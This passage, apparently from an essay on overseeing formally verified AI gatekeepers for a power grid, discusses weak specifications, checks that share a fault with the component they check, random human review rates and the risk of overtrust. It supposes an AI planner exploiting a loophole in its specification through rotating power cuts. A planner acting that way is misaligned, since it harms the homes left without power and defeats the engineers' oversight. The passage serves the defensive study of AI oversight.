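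If an altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak, or the change may not affect what the program does. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore looks for a different program that also passes verification and an input on which its output differs from the original's. Finding them proves that the specification allows both behaviours, but a person still has to decide whether both are acceptable. The search can also be slow, because a single routine may have hundreds of altered versions to verify.

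*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes a fault that the usual tests for vacuity miss. A check compared two quantities that both came from the faulty component, so the fault changed both and they still agreed. Similarly, if the gatekeeper compares a plan's total reserve with the sum of the reserves listed in the same plan, the figures will match even when the planner has counted a broken generator in both. The check needs at least one figure that doesn't come from the planner, such as one based on the engineers' own list of working generators.

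Any of these tests could miss the rotating 55-minute power cuts. It might be better to ask an AI system to find the certified plan that leaves homes without power for the most hours in total. It would probably propose rotating cuts, and the engineers could fix the definition before the real planner exploited it. The search needs a measure of harm other than the specification, so it would still miss harms that nobody thought to measure.

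### Independent models and a fixed rate of checks

A second world model built from different data and assumptions can lower the estimated risk far more than a second verifier, as the earlier table showed. The invented grid company also needs people to keep checking individual verdicts, even when the record looks good. Its reviews fell to 1% of maintenance jobs and found only about one of the 100 wrong certificates.

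The review rate should depend on the error rate that the company would refuse to accept, not on how many errors it has found so far. If 1% of the maintenance certificates are wrong, about 300 random reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That is 3% of the year's 10,000 jobs. At £200 each, the reviews cost £60,000 and keep one and a half engineers in practice. If the error rate is 0.2%, the company needs about 1,500 reviews for the same chance. A domain with only 500 jobs a year needs to review a much larger share of them, because reviewing 3% would find an error only about 14% of the time at a 1% error rate.

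The company should choose the cases at random and include refusals, since wrong refusals rarely come to light otherwise. Reviewers should work from their own data and reach a conclusion before they see the gatekeeper's verdict, so that it can't sway them. The company could also include a few plans it knows are faulty to measure how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons on their baggage scanners. Leveson's argument for prescribed processes applies well here, because a rule fixed in advance prevents a manager from cutting reviews after a good year.

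The case for a fixed rate rests on this arithmetic, not on a trial in a real company. The reviews will probably miss a fault that affects one certificate in 100,000, and reviewers trained by the model's builders may accept the same wrong assumption.

### Showing people the assumptions and counterexamples

Ammann's programme also funds research on interfaces that help people review specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the control room, a counterexample might be a map with a note that 200,000 northern homes could lose power for 55 minutes under this certificate. An operator can judge whether that is acceptable without reading any logic. Seeing such cases might help people avoid the error in the capture-the-flag experiments, where they seemed to stop looking after finding one way to win. But the software can only show cases that its world model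 can represent.

There is little evidence about how people use any of these measures. The monitors ran on simulated systems, the specification tests ran on programs, and the review of DeepMind's argument involved six people who had chosen to use the method. Students using LeanSide caught most mistranslations of their own proofs, but drawing paths did not clearly make people better at judging somebody else's rules.

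More disclosure could even make overtrust worse. In another message in the *NYTimes* thread, safety engineers still disagreed about whether an explicit safety argument might increase confirmation bias and make good review harder. A table of five assumptions looks thorough, and "101 in a million" looks like a measurement. In the robo-adviser study, people who read that FinBot was formally verified felt they understood it better, even though the description included what the proof did not ensure. A manager could also point to the table after a blackout to show that he had considered the risks.

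Hiding the assumptions would be worse, because the operator who notices the frozen thermometer could not connect it to the certificate. The list of assumptions should be short, and each one should have a warning sign she can check herself.

The control-room experiment proposed earlier could test whether such a list misleads people. If the list doesn't mention short power cuts, it can't help people judge the rotating cuts on day 36. If people who see the list approve that plan more often than people who see only that a proof exists, the list has made them more confident about something it doesn't cover.
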